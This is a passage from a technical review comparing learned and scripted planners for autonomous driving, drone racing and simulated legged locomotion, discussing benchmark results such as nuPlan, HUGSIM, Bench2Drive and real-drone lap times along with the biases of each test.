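| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37 |

The top seven planners score within about two points of each other in tests where other cars react to them. FlowDrive, a network that imitates human drivers, scores well below them without scripted steps. FlowDrive* adds hand-written steps that vary the network's paths and select one, which raises the score by almost eight points.

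Mosaic combines FlowDrive* with PDM-Closed. Le Large and colleagues ran a control showing that its lower number of at-fault collisions does not come from mixing learned and scripted planning. Mosaic also has a stricter collision check, which works at every speed and brakes at 8 m/s², about twice as hard as the original.

| Planner | At-fault collisions on Val14 |
|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original check | 25 |
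| PDM-Closed, stricter check | 17 |
| FlowDrive*, original check | 25 |
| FlowDrive*, stricter check | 15 |
| Mosaic, stricter check | 16 |
| Mosaic, no check | 40 |

Mosaic improves safety by 36% over the original PDM-Closed. Adding the stricter check to PDM-Closed, with no learning, is enough to improve it by 32%. Combining the planners does raise the overall score to 94.2, from 92.4 for PDM-Closed and 93.4 for FlowDrive* with the same check.

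Le Large and colleagues also reviewed Mosaic's 16 collisions and concluded that no planner could have avoided ten of them. In five, the run starts during an unavoidable collision or just before one. In the other five, the car hits an object that was a detection error in the original recording. If every planner has those ten collisions, the avoidable ones fall from 15 for the original PDM-Closed to 6 for Mosaic. That is a 60% reduction rather than 36%, but the numbers are too small to rank the leading planners by safety.

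RAD shows how much the best-known script, PDM-Closed, could still be improved. *RAD-LAD* describes RAD as an extension of PDM-Closed that redraws its candidate lines at every time step and adds neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones. It also favours paths that end closer to the destination and relaxes some traffic rules when the way ahead is blocked. Redrawing the lines was an obvious step, since a comment in PDM-Closed's published code marks it as unfinished work.

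RAD also chooses among paths taken from human driving data, so it isn't purely hand-written. Those paths seem to matter little. On a set of ordinary scenarios, redrawing the lines added 1.2 points, and adding the human paths raised the score by another 0.5.

On Val14, RAD is only 0.2 points above PDM-Closed, but on interPlan it scores 72 against 42. PDM-Closed was therefore a weak baseline for interPlan, though still a strong one for Val14. Mosaic scores 54 on interPlan, which is 12 points above PDM-Closed but 18 below RAD, a mostly hand-written planner released a month earlier. LAD, a planner based on a small language model, scores 40 alone and raises RAD's score by only two points when added to it.

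The best planner therefore depends on the test. On Val14, hybrids lead, and the best learned planners are slightly ahead of the best scripts. On interPlan, RAD does almost as well as the leading hybrid. GIGAFLOW and CaRL have no interPlan scores in these comparisons, so it is unclear whether the strongest learned planners could match RAD on that test.

### Benchmark features that favour scripts

PDM-Closed's main advantage is that it chooses paths with almost the same formula nuPlan uses to score them. Two results roughly indicate the size of this advantage. Changing CaRL's reward to match the metric, along with doubling its training data, added about 2.5 points. One of the textbook planners that Look tested chooses paths with its own formula and scores 90.0 on Val14 with replayed cars, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed. A script can do well without copying the metric, but an advantage of two or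 three points is as large as the gap between the leading planners.

PDM-Closed also predicts how the car will follow its plan by simulating nuPlan's steering controller. Most learned planners output a path and have no say in how the controller follows it. Jaeger and colleagues found that even the recorded human path scores only 93.5 with nuPlan's standard controller, but 96.2 with a more accurate one. A similar change raised LAD's score by 4.1 points. CaRL avoids the problem by controlling the car directly.

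The extra information is harder to defend in CARLA. PDM-Lite gets the type and location of upcoming dangers from the simulator, and it has special rules for some of them. No perception system could supply this information. PlanT, a network trained to imitate PDM-Lite, scored 62 without it, compared with PDM-Lite's 73. Part of the gap must come from imperfect imitation, so it doesn't measure exactly how much the information helps. Still, PDM-Lite's score is poor evidence that a script with CaRL's inputs would beat CaRL.

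The simulated traffic may favour scripts too, since nuPlan's reacting cars also run on IDM. These cars stay in the middle of their lanes and respond only to what is directly ahead. Recorded human drives score 94 among replayed cars but only 80 among IDM cars, which often fail to make room where the real drivers did. Networks that imitate humans also score lower in IDM traffic. Diffusion Planner, one of the strongest, drops from 89.6 to 82.7. PDM-Closed loses less than one point, so its high Val14 score doesn't depend on IDM traffic, but much of its lead over imitation learning does.

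### More realistic traffic

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng and colleagues replace the IDM cars with a model trained on recorded traffic. The model controls the vehicles that interact most with the planner's car, and the rest follow their recordings. They tested planners on two smaller sets of nuPlan scenarios, an ordinary sample called Test14-random and a set of difficult cases called Test14-hard.

| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
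|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (scripted) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (scripted) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

In the more realistic traffic, the scripted planners score lower and most of the learned planners score higher. PDM-Closed still leads on ordinary scenarios, but its lead shrinks from 8 points to 2. On hard scenarios, Diffusion Planner goes from 6 points behind PDM-Closed to 8 points ahead.

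The new traffic is closer to real driving by several measures, including how often cars come close to colliding. It may also favour planners that imitate human drivers. The recorded human drive gains 17 or 18 points, which suggests that the simulated cars behave much as they did in the recording. A planner that copies the human would then benefit from other drivers' responses to that human. Diffusion Planner also uses the same type of neural network as the traffic model, so the two could produce similar driving behaviour.

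The reversal on hard scenarios also occurs with ordinary replayed traffic. For Test14-hard in that setting, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) lists a score of 65.1 for PDM-Closed and scores of 77.2 and 78.5 for two recent learned planners, PlannerRFT and LAP. But when IDM controls the other cars, PDM-Closed beats both.

### Tests that favour learning

Test14-hard is biased against PDM-Closed, because its designers selected scenarios in which PDM-Closed did badly. Any planner would look worse on scenarios chosen this way, and a rival with different weaknesses would look better by comparison. *RAD-LAD* reports that PDM-Closed scores 10.8 points below human drivers on Test14-hard, while RAD scores only 5.4 points below them. About half of PDM-Closed's gap was therefore due to missing features, such as lane changes, that a programmer could add.

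Despite this handicap, PDM-Closed scored 75.2 among IDM cars, while the best purely learned planner in that comparison scored 70.8. The two biases have opposite effects, and neither paper measures how far they cancel out. They also affect averages across tests. *ExecDiffuser* reports a mean of 85.6 over six nuPlan settings for its learned planner and 84.5 for PDM-Closed, but two of the six are versions of Test14-hard.

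Distelzweig and colleagues argue that Val14 is too easy because a planner can nearly solve it by following its lane and checking for collisions. They built a harder test from 1,000 highly interactive scenes in Waymo's driving data, and another from 1,000 random scenes. A planner scores zero on a scene unless it reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision. They also used eight types of traffic, including IDM, replayed recordings and RL agents with different driving styles.

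On the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, the self-play network scored 45 and PDM-Closed scored 24. The network also scored higher in the other seven types of traffic. On the random scenes, each planner scored higher in four of the eight types. A hybrid that switches to the network only when all of PDM-Closed's candidate paths fail beat both planners in 15 of the 16 combinations of scene set and traffic type. It also scored 92.5 on Val14, where the network alone scored 67.

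The interactive set puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, much as Test14-hard does, because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. When Distelzweig and colleagues ranked scenes for selection, they halved the score of any scene that required neither a turn nor a lane change. Their comparison leaves out RAD, a script that can change lanes, so it is unclear how much a better script would reduce the network's 21-point lead.

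## Driving planners that rely on learned perception

The scripted planners that did well on nuPlan had a perfect view of the road. A real car has to perceive the road through its sensors, and it sometimes makes mistakes. A scripted planner could be more sensitive to those mistakes than a learned one, so its good results on nuPlan might not carry over to real roads.

In November 2026, *Look* tested sixteen textbook planners in place of the one in UniAD, a camera-based driving network from 2023, and left UniAD's perception unchanged. The best of them drove clearly better than UniAD's own planner, but seven of the sixteen scored lower than UniAD's.

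### Replacing UniAD's planner

UniAD is a chain of trained modules that track other road users, map the road, forecast everyone's motion and predict which areas will be occupied. A learned planner turns the modules' internal features into a path. Look compared the textbook planners with UniAD's standard version, which adds a conventional optimiser and is therefore a hybrid of learned and conventional planning.

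The textbook planners received UniAD's list of road users with six-second forecasts, its estimate of where the road is, the car's own motion and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They had no map. Like UniAD, they returned six waypoints half a second apart, and the same controller drove the car along them.

Each textbook planner combines one of four path sources with one of four trajectory methods. The path source determines where the car drives. The simplest is a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles. A* divides the area into half-metre squares and finds the best-scoring route through the free ones. Hybrid A* also tracks the car's heading, so it produces only paths that the car can steer. RRT* grows a tree of random points towards the goal.

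The trajectory method sets the car's speed and how far it departs from the path. A lattice planner generates many smooth candidates and selects the collision-free one with the lowest penalty. An optimiser adjusts the car's controls to reduce a penalty. The s-t search keeps the path fixed and chooses only the speed along it. The dynamic window approach compares arcs that the car could start driving within half a second.

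The best combination on UniAD's perception was hybrid A* with the optimiser:

1. The planner draws several curves ahead of the car. Among those that match the turn command, it keeps the one that stays longest on what UniAD takes to be road.
2. It sets a goal on this curve, just beyond the distance the car can cover in three seconds.
3. It marks standing objects as obstacles. It makes an exception for a stopped vehicle in the middle of the lane and in line with it, which may only be waiting in traffic.
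4. Hybrid A* joins short arcs into a path to the goal and checks the car's full outline against the obstacles.
5. The optimiser plans the next three seconds. Its cost covers comfort, speed, distance from the path, closeness to other road users and leaving the road. At each time step it compares the car's planned position with where UniAD expects each moving road user to be at that moment.
6. Because the optimiser can get stuck in a poor solution, it starts from several guesses: the path itself, copies shifted to the left and right, and a braking manoeuvre. The planner returns the cheapest result without a collision.

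Look chose the planners' settings by random search, using 120 training scenes from nuScenes and, separately, 84 training scenarios from nuPlan. The nuScenes search minimised the sum of the collision rate and the distance to the human driver's path. Look does not report how many settings the searches tried.

The lattice planner did best on both nuScenes and nuPlan when it followed the road or the mapped route without a path search. The planner's error on nuScenes was 0.735 metres by UniAD's own metric, compared with 0.947 for UniAD. It collided more often than UniAD on a coarse collision test (0.75% against 0.28%) but less often on a stricter one (0.14% against 0.53%). On nuPlan's Test14-hard with reacting cars, it scored 79.3, four points above PDM-Closed.

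### Nine wins and seven losses

The closed-loop test on learned perception took place in HUGSIM, which renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives. Its 436 scenarios include cars that stand in the way, approach, cross or steer at the vehicle. A run ends at the first collision, when the car leaves or completes the route, or after about 100 seconds. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the score for a run of T steps as

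$$R \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} NC_t \cdot DAC_t \cdot \frac{5\,TTC_t + 2\,COM_t}{7}$$

R is the share of the route that the car completes. NC and DAC check for collisions and for leaving the road, while TTC and COM rate time to collision and comfort. Look used the nuScenes settings on HUGSIM without any further tuning. On a scale of 0 to 100, UniAD's planner scored 32.0, and the textbook planners scored as follows:

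| Path source | Lattice | Optimiser | s-t search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | **41.8** | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine planners beat UniAD's planner and seven did not. Each difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and six of the gains and two of the losses are larger than two standard errors.

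Picking the best of sixteen exaggerates its lead, but probably not by much. If all sixteen were truly as good as UniAD's planner, the luckiest would lead by only about 2.7 points on average, and the actual lead is 9.7. The runner-up, at 41.0, uses the same optimiser on another kind of steerable path. (The standard errors treat the scenarios as independent, although many are variants of the same drive, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

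An engineer might not have chosen hybrid A* with the optimiser in advance. The lattice planner on the reference line had the lowest error on nuScenes but gained only 2.8 points on HUGSIM, and the median gain across all sixteen planners was just under 2 points. A well-chosen textbook planner can therefore drive much better than UniAD's planner with the same perception, but a typical one is only slightly better.

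The best planner's gain depends on the hazard:

| Inserted car | Hybrid A* with optimiser | UniAD's planner | Gain ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steers at the vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

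In the 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it 31 times and the textbook planner 13 times. Neither planner handles a car that steers at it, because both use UniAD's forecasts, which do not predict the turn. Whether they collide then depends on timing, and UniAD's planner drives faster and has sometimes already passed when the other car arrives. The textbook planner also leaves the route more often in turns, where UniAD's estimate of the road often misses the branch the car should take.

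### Caution and the scoring rules

The best textbook planner accelerates more slowly than UniAD's planner, which might explain its gain. All runs begin at 1 m/s. After one second, the textbook planner is moving at 2.2 m/s and UniAD's planner at 3.5 m/s.

Look found that the textbook planner gained less where it drove much slower. It gained 4.0 points in the 133 scenarios where it was more than 1.5 m/s slower over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points in the 110 where the speeds differed by less than 0.5 m/s. Caution is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the gain should then be largest where the planner is much slower. This is weaker evidence than a comparison at equal speed, because the planner may slow down most in the scenarios where any planner would score badly.

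All sixteen planners collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route. Caution more plausibly explains the others' lower collision rates.

HUGSIM's scoring rules may also favour the textbook planner, because they do not account for the direction of travel and so do not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. nuPlan does penalise this. On its Val14 benchmark, the optimiser scored 86.6 when it followed the mapped route and 81.6 when it followed hybrid A*, whose paths cut corners through the oncoming lane. On HUGSIM, switching from the reference line to hybrid A* raised the optimiser's score from 35.6 to 41.8.

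The score also gives little weight to turns, one of the textbook planner's weaknesses. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10% to 16% of failed HUGSIM runs end at a turn. Replayed recordings of human drives scored 88 without inserted cars and 15 with them, because a recording cannot react to them. HUGSIM therefore mostly tests how a planner reacts to other cars, where the textbook planner gains most.

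### Separating planning errors from perception errors

When a camera-based system crashes, either it did not detect the danger properly or it planned badly. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of Look's runs, and the best textbook planner had these results in the same scenarios:

| Textbook planner's result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Completed the route | 31 |
| Also hit a car | 131 |
| Neither | 20 |

Look attributes the 31 crashes to UniAD's planner because the textbook planner finished the route with the same perception network. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Once the two planners' paths diverge, they get different images and so different detections. A slower car may also avoid a collision by luck, without detecting anything. Some of the 131 shared crashes, meanwhile, could be planning errors that both planners made. Running the textbook planner with the simulator's true positions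 would help separate these from perception errors, but Look did not do this.

Ljungbergh and colleagues measured perception directly in their NeuroNCAP tests. UniAD located a stationary car 5 to 25 metres away at least 97% of the time, counting any detection that overlapped the car or lay within 2 metres of it. It located oncoming cars 83% of the time at the closest range and 97% slightly further away. These figures support the conclusion, drawn from the braking rule, that UniAD's main problem was planning.

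Using UniAD's detections, the simple braking rule scored an average of 2.65 out of 5 across the three types of scenario. UniAD itself averaged 0.73 without its optimiser and 1.84 with it. But the rule crashed in 69.9% of runs, and UniAD with its optimiser crashed in 68.7%. The rule scored higher because it hit cars more slowly and avoided most of the stationary ones, although UniAD avoided more of the moving ones.

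A hand-written step can also cause crashes. UniAD's optimiser moves each waypoint separately, and it sometimes pushed waypoints to the wrong side, which steered the car into the obstacle. But when Ljungbergh and colleagues added the same kind of optimiser to VAD, the other camera-based planner they tested, VAD's crash rate fell from 92.5% to 50.7%. That was also lower than the 68.7% crash rate of the simple script, which applied the braking rule to VAD's detections.

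*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) estimates how much perfect perception helps by swapping the inputs of two learned planners. PLUTO normally receives exact positions and a map. Its driving score fell from 64.7 to 61.4 when it used VAD's learned perception instead. VAD's score rose from 44.3 to 48.8 when it received the exact information. Both changes are small compared with the 20-point gap between the planners' original scores. A scripted planner might lose more than PLUTO did, because a network can learn during training to tolerate perception errors.

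Gao and colleagues tried another way to locate the error, which was to correct the plans from outside. They took 42 failed turns in which three camera-based systems ran wide, and rotated each new plan by the angle between the car's heading and the human driver's path. The rotation, typically under 2 degrees, rescued 20 of the turns. Rotating by the same angle in a random direction rescued one. Small errors in the plan were therefore enough to cause many of the failures, though the systems may have planned badly because they misjudged their own heading.

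### Newer learned systems

UniAD is an old system to compare against, and newer learned systems score much higher on the same 436 scenarios. *WA-JEPA* (Wang, Xiang et al., 2026) describes a network that predicts future camera features and the car's path together. *DriveWLA* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) combines a model that predicts future video with one trained on images and text. HUGSIM's easy tier has no inserted cars, and most of the attacking cars are in the extreme tier.

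| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| DriveWLA | 73.9 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 42.3 |
| Hybrid A* with optimiser, on UniAD | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 41.8 |
| DrivoR (learned) | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 35.3 |
| UniAD | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 32.0 |

WA-JEPA leads the textbook planner by 3 points overall, and DriveWLA is about level with it. WA-JEPA and DriveWLA each use their own perception, so the table compares whole systems rather than planners. UniAD's perception may be limiting the textbook planner. On scenes from KITTI-360, one of HUGSIM's four source datasets, UniAD scores under 6 and WA-JEPA about 30, and the textbook planner's gain over UniAD is smallest there. Look tested the textbook planners on only one perception system, so it is unclear how they would compare with a strong learned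 planner on better perception.

*TerraTransfer++* (2026) describes a learned system that scores 54.7 in Look's comparison. Its lead is tentative because its developers adapted it with 300,000 frames from HUGSIM's own reconstructions and scored it differently.

Gao and colleagues cite NavSafe-∞, a test in another simulator that covers 28 kinds of dangerous event. A rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 62% for the best of 20 learned policies. They do not say what input the rule-based planner receives. If it receives exact positions, the result is open to the same objection as the scripts' results on nuPlan.

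### A hand-written layer after a learned planner

Engineers can also keep a learned planner and correct its output. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* describes CLRE, a hand-designed layer that can change or replace the path proposed by the learned planner VAD. CLRE optimises the path from eight or more initial guesses, using a score that rewards progress and penalises closeness to other road users. It then discards every candidate that comes within 5 cm of another road user's predicted outline and follows the highest-scoring one left. If none is left, the car follows the centre of its route. A forward radar limits the speed and can trigger emergency braking.

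The developers set the cost weights by hand and tested CLRE on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator:

| Measure | VAD | VAD with CLRE |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 42.3 | 55.9 |
| Route completed | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Collisions | 117 | 97 |
| Collisions per km | 8.19 | 5.62 |

Much of the improvement comes from getting the car to move. On one route, VAD never left its starting point, while VAD with CLRE completed it.

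The car with CLRE had 17% fewer collisions (97 against 117) and, because it drove about a fifth further, 31% fewer per kilometre. Two equally safe planners would produce collision counts at least this uneven nearly one time in five, so the rate per kilometre is the stronger evidence.

CLRE has radar, which VAD lacks. On the first 36 routes, removing the radar and the new braking rules lowered the driving score only from 63.6 to 61.6 but raised collisions from 10 to 16. The radar therefore explains little of the higher score, though it may explain a good part of the fall in collisions.

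CLRE also reduced collisions for two other learned planners, from 17 to 9 for UniAD and from 20 to 5 for DriveTransformer. These tests covered only 11 routes, and DriveTransformer completed less of them with CLRE than without it.

VAD may also have been a weak learned baseline. *Bench2Drive-Plan* raised its score from 44.3 to 56.4 by changing its modelling and training settings but not its overall architecture. This gain is almost as large as the one from CLRE, and CLRE might help the better-trained version less. Both improved versions of VAD still score far below the 86.8 that HiP-AD, a camera-based learned system, achieves on Bench2Drive.

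## Drones in races, walking robots and ground navigation

In a drone race, a quadrotor has to fly through gates in a fixed order as fast as it can. Flying at full thrust leaves little thrust for corrections, so small errors end in crashes. Reinforcement learning's best-controlled win over hand-written methods came in drone racing in 2023. A year later, a better-designed classical controller matched the learned agent's lap times and crashed less often.

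### Reinforcement learning against optimal control

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared RL with *optimal control*, which uses a physical model of the drone to compute the best commands. Its usual form is *model predictive control* (MPC). Many times a second, the controller finds the sequence of commands that minimizes a cost function over a short horizon, carries out the first command and starts again. The geometric controller in the quadrotor study does not search this way, but people still write MPC's model and cost function as formulas, so MPC counts as a scripted controller, though an elaborate one.

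Song and colleagues tested two versions:

- **Trajectory tracking** computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours. MPC then tries to keep the drone at the planned position at each moment.
- **Contouring control** follows a path without a timetable. Its cost rewards progress along the path and penalises distance from it, so the controller can adjust its timing in flight.

The learned agent was a network with two layers of 256 units, trained in simulation with PPO. It had no planned path. At each time step it received the reward

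$$r_k = \|g - p_{k-1}\| - \|g - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|$$

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rate of rotation. A drone that gets 20 cm closer to the gate while rotating at 5 radians per second earns 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. A crash costs 10 points, and finishing the race earns 10.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them on that model with random changes to thrust and drag, on a simulation with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The track had seven gates, and each simulated test used 50 random starting positions. The table shows average lap time and success rate.

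| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The classical controllers flew the fastest laps when the drone behaved much as their model predicted, but they often crashed even then. On the real drone, trajectory tracking crashed right after launch. RL was faster than contouring control and had a failure rate of 15% rather than 50%, a safety gain of 70%.

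The learned agent had trained with a simulated control delay and random variation in thrust and drag, while contouring control depended on an expert who adjusted its settings by hand at the track, so their preparation was not quite equal. The table also shows the classical methods at close to full speed. Earlier researchers had made them more reliable by slowing them down. Trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit completed every flight at 6.12 seconds a lap, and contouring control flew at 5.8 seconds a lap. Song and colleagues did not fly the learned agent at those speeds, so the full safety-performance curves are unknown.

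### What the learned agent did better

Song and colleagues also tested whether RL won because it is better at minimising a given cost. They trained an agent to follow the planned trajectory with the same cost that MPC used. The agent tracked the trajectory less accurately than MPC on both simulated drones.

They then trained two agents with the same RL algorithm and no random variation, one to follow the planned trajectory and the other to maximize the gate-progress reward. Both flew well on the simple model. On the realistic simulation, the trajectory follower failed while the gate-progress agent passed every gate, so the advantage came from the objective.

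The fastest possible trajectory uses nearly all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind can't catch up. A tracking controller still steers towards the point where the drone should be by now, which can take it into the edge of a gate. The gate-progress agent doesn't follow a timed trajectory, and it learned to fly closer to the centre of each gate, which left more room for error.

Song and colleagues say that RL optimises the task directly. More precisely, RL and the classical controller optimise different proxies for lap time. RL needs a proxy because lap time comes too late in the flight to be a useful training signal. The experiment also does not show whether a classical controller could do as well with a better objective.

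### Classical controllers catch up

In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) redesigned contouring control and flew it on the same track with the same type of drone. Their controller lets the drone fly anywhere inside an imaginary tunnel that is wide between gates and narrow at each gate. The tunnel replaced a cost term that had to be adjusted gate by gate, which reduced the number of settings on this track from 18 to 8. An automatic search then tuned the settings over 600 simulated episodes of three laps each. Krinner and colleagues also added a correction to their model of the drone, fitted to real flight data from the same track.

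| Controller on the real drone | Lap time (s) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old contouring control, tuned automatically | 5.67 | 59% |
| With the tunnel | 5.41 | 100% |
| With the tunnel and corrected model | 5.38 | 100% |
| RL | 5.35 | 85% |

With tuning alone, the old controller still failed in about 40% of its attempts. The improvement came from adding the tunnel, even without the corrected model. In the quadrotor study, the classical controller was good enough in its published form once it had proper settings and information, whereas this controller needed a better structure.

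The gap between 100% and 85% is only limited evidence that the new controller is safer than RL. The RL figures are identical to those in the 2023 paper, so they probably come from the earlier flights. The smallest sample that gives 85% is 17 of 20 laps. If that was RL's result and the new controller completed 30 of 30, all three failures would occur in RL's laps about 6% of the time even if the two controllers were equally reliable. Thirty clean laps are also compatible with a true failure rate of 10%. The mathematical safety guarantee applies when the controller forbids the drone from leaving a tunnel, but the flown version only penalised leaving it, so that the computer could solve the problem in time.

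The later comparison may even favour the script, since Krinner and colleagues used a new classical controller and an old RL agent. Automatically tuning their controller also takes much longer than training the RL agent. To run, the controller has to solve an optimisation problem 100 times a second, which it did on a desktop computer beside the track, whereas a trained network only has to calculate its output.

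*Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (Zhao, Guan and Li, 2025) tests the explanation about objectives by giving a version of the gate-progress objective to a classical controller that needs no training on the track. The controller tries thousands of random command sequences in a simulation of the next 0.6 seconds and averages them, giving the most weight to those that score best. It can therefore handle the jump from one gate to the next, which conventional solvers can't because they need a smooth objective.

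On a small circular track with a real drone, the sampling method finished in 6.56 seconds with the gate-progress objective and 7.13 seconds with the contouring objective, which supports Song and colleagues' explanation. But a conventional solver with the contouring objective finished in 5.84 seconds. In simulation, where the sampling method could try four times as many sequences, contouring was faster on two of three tracks. A better objective can therefore help a classical controller, but it does not always matter more than a better solver. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every method instead of tuning each one, and they did not test an RL agent.

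Researchers still disagree about whether RL or classical control performs better. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) describes contouring control as more consistent than RL in real flights, with comparable lap times. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on car control, calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach at the limit of handling. Two of its main examples are RL's wins over human champions in a racing game and a drone race. These wins are weak evidence of how RL would perform against a well-designed classical controller.

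### Races against people

A drone can beat a professional pilot without a learned controller. *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) reports that its controller flew faster laps than a world-class human. Song and colleagues later used that controller as a baseline. Their own learned agent beat three champion pilots in 2022, but it had a 36-camera motion-capture system that measured the drone's position 400 times a second. The pilots had no such system, and they reacted with more delay than the agent.

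Drones flew without motion capture in a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and teams could not measure the track precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. One network finds the gates in the camera image, a conventional filter combines these detections with a model of the drone to estimate its position, and a small RL-trained network sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. The system's fastest time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, and it beat the other AI teams and three human world champions.

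The win shows that a learned controller can race without outside help. It does not show how much the controller contributed, because the teams also differed in how well they estimated their position. The winners also did plenty of tuning, training a series of networks with different rewards and gate sizes. These ranged from a cautious network that took about 23 seconds to an aggressive one that took about 16. The cautious network completed 88% of its 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware or development problems. The aggressive one flew the final against a human pilot, and neither drone recorded a finishing time.

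### Walking to a fixed rhythm

Simulated walking has a much simpler hand-written rival. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint of a simulated robot with an oscillator:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here q_i is the desired angle of joint i, a_i the size of the swing and b_i its midpoint. The phase shift φ_i sets when the joint moves relative to the others. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and another while it is negative, which lets a leg swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds.

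A joint that swings 0.5 radians either side of a midpoint of 0.1 moves between −0.4 and 0.6 radians. If the fast half of the movement runs at two cycles per second and the slow half at one, the halves take 0.25 and 0.5 seconds, so a full step takes 0.75 seconds. A one-legged robot with three joints needs seven numbers: three swing sizes, two phase shifts and two speeds. Its midpoints and the remaining phase shift are zero.

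The controller never observes whether the robot is upright or where its feet are. Its actions depend only on time, so it is also a trivial policy. A lower-level controller does measure the joint angles and applies the torque needed to reach the desired angles.

Raffin and colleagues tuned the oscillators with an automatic search for high task reward, using a million simulated steps. They trained the learned agents for the same number of steps and mostly used settings from the original papers, so both approaches received fairly equal effort. They compared the oscillators with three RL algorithms that train neural networks (PPO, DDPG and SAC) and with linear policies, in which each joint's command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. Mania, Guy and Recht showed in 2018 that a simple random search over those weights could compete with deep RL on such tasks.

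| Task | Oscillators | Linear | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 265 | 4,514 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 25 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 563 | 3,192 |

The oscillators beat the best learned agent only on Swimmer. On the other four tasks, SAC scored between 2.1 and 4.4 times as high. (The paper lists the same score and error for PPO on Hopper and Walker, so one entry is probably a copying mistake.) The oscillators compared well with the older or simpler learning methods. On average they had 800 times fewer parameters than PPO and 27,000 times fewer than SAC, and they took two minutes to tune, compared with 30 minutes for SAC on a graphics card.

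The oscillators were not fully tuned either. With three times as many steps, their Ant score rose from 1,235 to 2,130 and their Walker score from 1,508 to 2,500, both still below SAC's scores with the smaller budget. SAC's results show that learning adds a lot to simulated walking, though a researcher who compared the oscillators only with PPO might conclude that it adds little.

Even these rankings may not carry over to another version of the same robot. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained agents on two common versions of Hopper, with 30 random seeds for each. Two algorithms that learn a model of their environment matched or beat SAC on one version and earned no reward on the other. The versions use different rewards, one has an extra joint, and only one ends a run when the robot falls over.

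### Faulty sensors and a real quadruped

Raffin and colleagues then corrupted one of the robots' sensors by adding noise, setting its reading to zero, or fixing it at a large value. SAC's performance fell quickly, while the linear policies and PPO degraded less. The oscillators were unaffected because they do not use that sensor, and the lower-level controller still received accurate joint angles. Pushing the robots at random did reduce the oscillators' performance.

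SAC's weakness was easy to reduce. An agent trained with noise on the same sensor learned to ignore the sensor, which wasn't needed for a good score. SAC had come to depend on it because it had always been reliable in training.

The strongest result for the oscillators came from a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with springs in its joints. Raffin and colleagues prepared both controllers in simulation, with a million steps each, and measured the average speed over ten runs:

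| Controller | Simulation (m/s) | Real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 |

SAC lost 95% of its speed on the real robot, while the oscillators lost 35%. SAC had learned to send rapid, jerky commands, which worked in a simulator that left out the motors' dynamics. An oscillator's output is smooth by design, so the search could not find that kind of solution. The drone network in the quadrotor study failed in much the same way as SAC when it was given realistic motors.

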